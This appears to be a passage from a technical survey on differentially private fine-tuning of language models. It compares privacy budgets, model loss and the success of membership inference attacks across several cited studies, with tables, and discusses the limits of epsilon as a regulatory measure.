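The limit applies to every attack, including those that use gradients. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no attack can find more than 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%. But with $\varepsilon=8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 3,000, and an attack could find practically all of them without violating the guarantee. Values like 8 are common. *Leaky Students* (2026), for example, describes a test at $\varepsilon=8$ with $C=1$ and $\sigma$ between 0.6 and 0.7 for mathematics and coding data.

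Each step of differentially private training adds to the total privacy loss, $\varepsilon$. Abadi and colleagues found a way to bound this total much more tightly. For 10,000 steps that each use 1% of the data, with $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, their method gives a bound of $\varepsilon\approx1.26$, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method.

### What private training costs

Jagannatha and colleagues trained their clinical models this way with $C=1$ and many noise levels. The table shows BERT's loss on test notes after one pass and the attention attack's highest advantage over three passes. BERT's loss was 3.49 without any training on hospital notes.

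| Noise $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Test loss | Attention attack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 6.15 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 5.65 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 3.82 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | very large | 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | about 10,000 | 1.18 | 1.7% |
| $10^{-20}$ | very large | 0.75 | 1.6% |

Ordinary training gave a loss of 0.59. At every noise level that gave a meaningful privacy guarantee, BERT became worse at predicting hospital notes than it was before training on them. It improved only when $\varepsilon$ was too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

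Jagannatha and colleagues conclude that $\varepsilon$ vastly overstates the leakage and that small amounts of noise are enough in practice. Their evidence is weak, because their attacks found little leakage even in models trained without protection, and stronger attacks now exist. The last row also shows low leakage with essentially no noise, so clipping may have prevented much of the leakage. The private models also trained for fewer passes, on at most 50 text samples per patient, which would have reduced the leakage further.

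The guarantee in the table covers one text sample, not one patient. For a patient with 50 samples, $\varepsilon$ is 50 times larger, so even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.22 becomes 11.

Private fine-tuning has since become much less damaging. Ran and colleagues combined it with LoRA on Llama-2, using fifteen attacks that included gradient norms. These are the best AUC of any attack and the loss on validation texts (which they call perplexity, although their formula is for the average loss):

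| Data | No protection: AUC | Loss | $\varepsilon=10$: AUC | Loss | $\varepsilon=0.1$: AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.765 | 1.098 | 0.539 | 1.223 | 0.531 | 1.969 |
| OAsst | 0.721 | 1.041 | 0.525 | 1.080 | 0.510 | 1.255 |
| MedQA | 0.775 | 0.950 | 0.527 | 1.090 | 0.516 | 1.473 |

The best of fifteen attacks would often score above 0.52 by chance, so these models leaked almost nothing that the attacks could detect, even at $\varepsilon=10$. That protection raised the models' true perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 4% to 15% and multiplied training time by 7 to 31.

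Other recent tests had similar results. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports that attacks on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell to nearly the level of random guessing at $\varepsilon=10$. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.548 at $\varepsilon=10$ and 0.512 at $\varepsilon=1$ for a language model that generates text by diffusion, with perplexities of 12.74 and 13.18, respectively.

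Simpler defences also helped, though they offer no guarantee. Ran and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random share of the network at each training step. On AG News, a dropout rate of 95% cut the best AUC from 0.765 to 0.610 with no change in the loss. On MedQA, the AUC fell only from 0.775 to 0.691. A penalty on large weights made no difference. *SOFT* (2025) protects only the examples that seem most vulnerable, to avoid the loss of quality from adding noise for all of them.

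Two models with the same $\varepsilon$ can differ greatly in how much they reveal about their training data. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) privately fine-tuned Llama-2 on profiles of fictional authors. They varied the batch size, learning rate and number of steps, adjusted the noise to keep $\varepsilon$ fixed, and kept only models that performed well on the task. At $\varepsilon=8$, some of these models named the right genre for over 80% of the fictional authors, while others did so for almost none. The guarantee still holds, because it is only an upper limit and a very loose one at that value. But a regulator who tested one model, found it safe and approved its $\varepsilon$ for general use could allow models that reveal far more.
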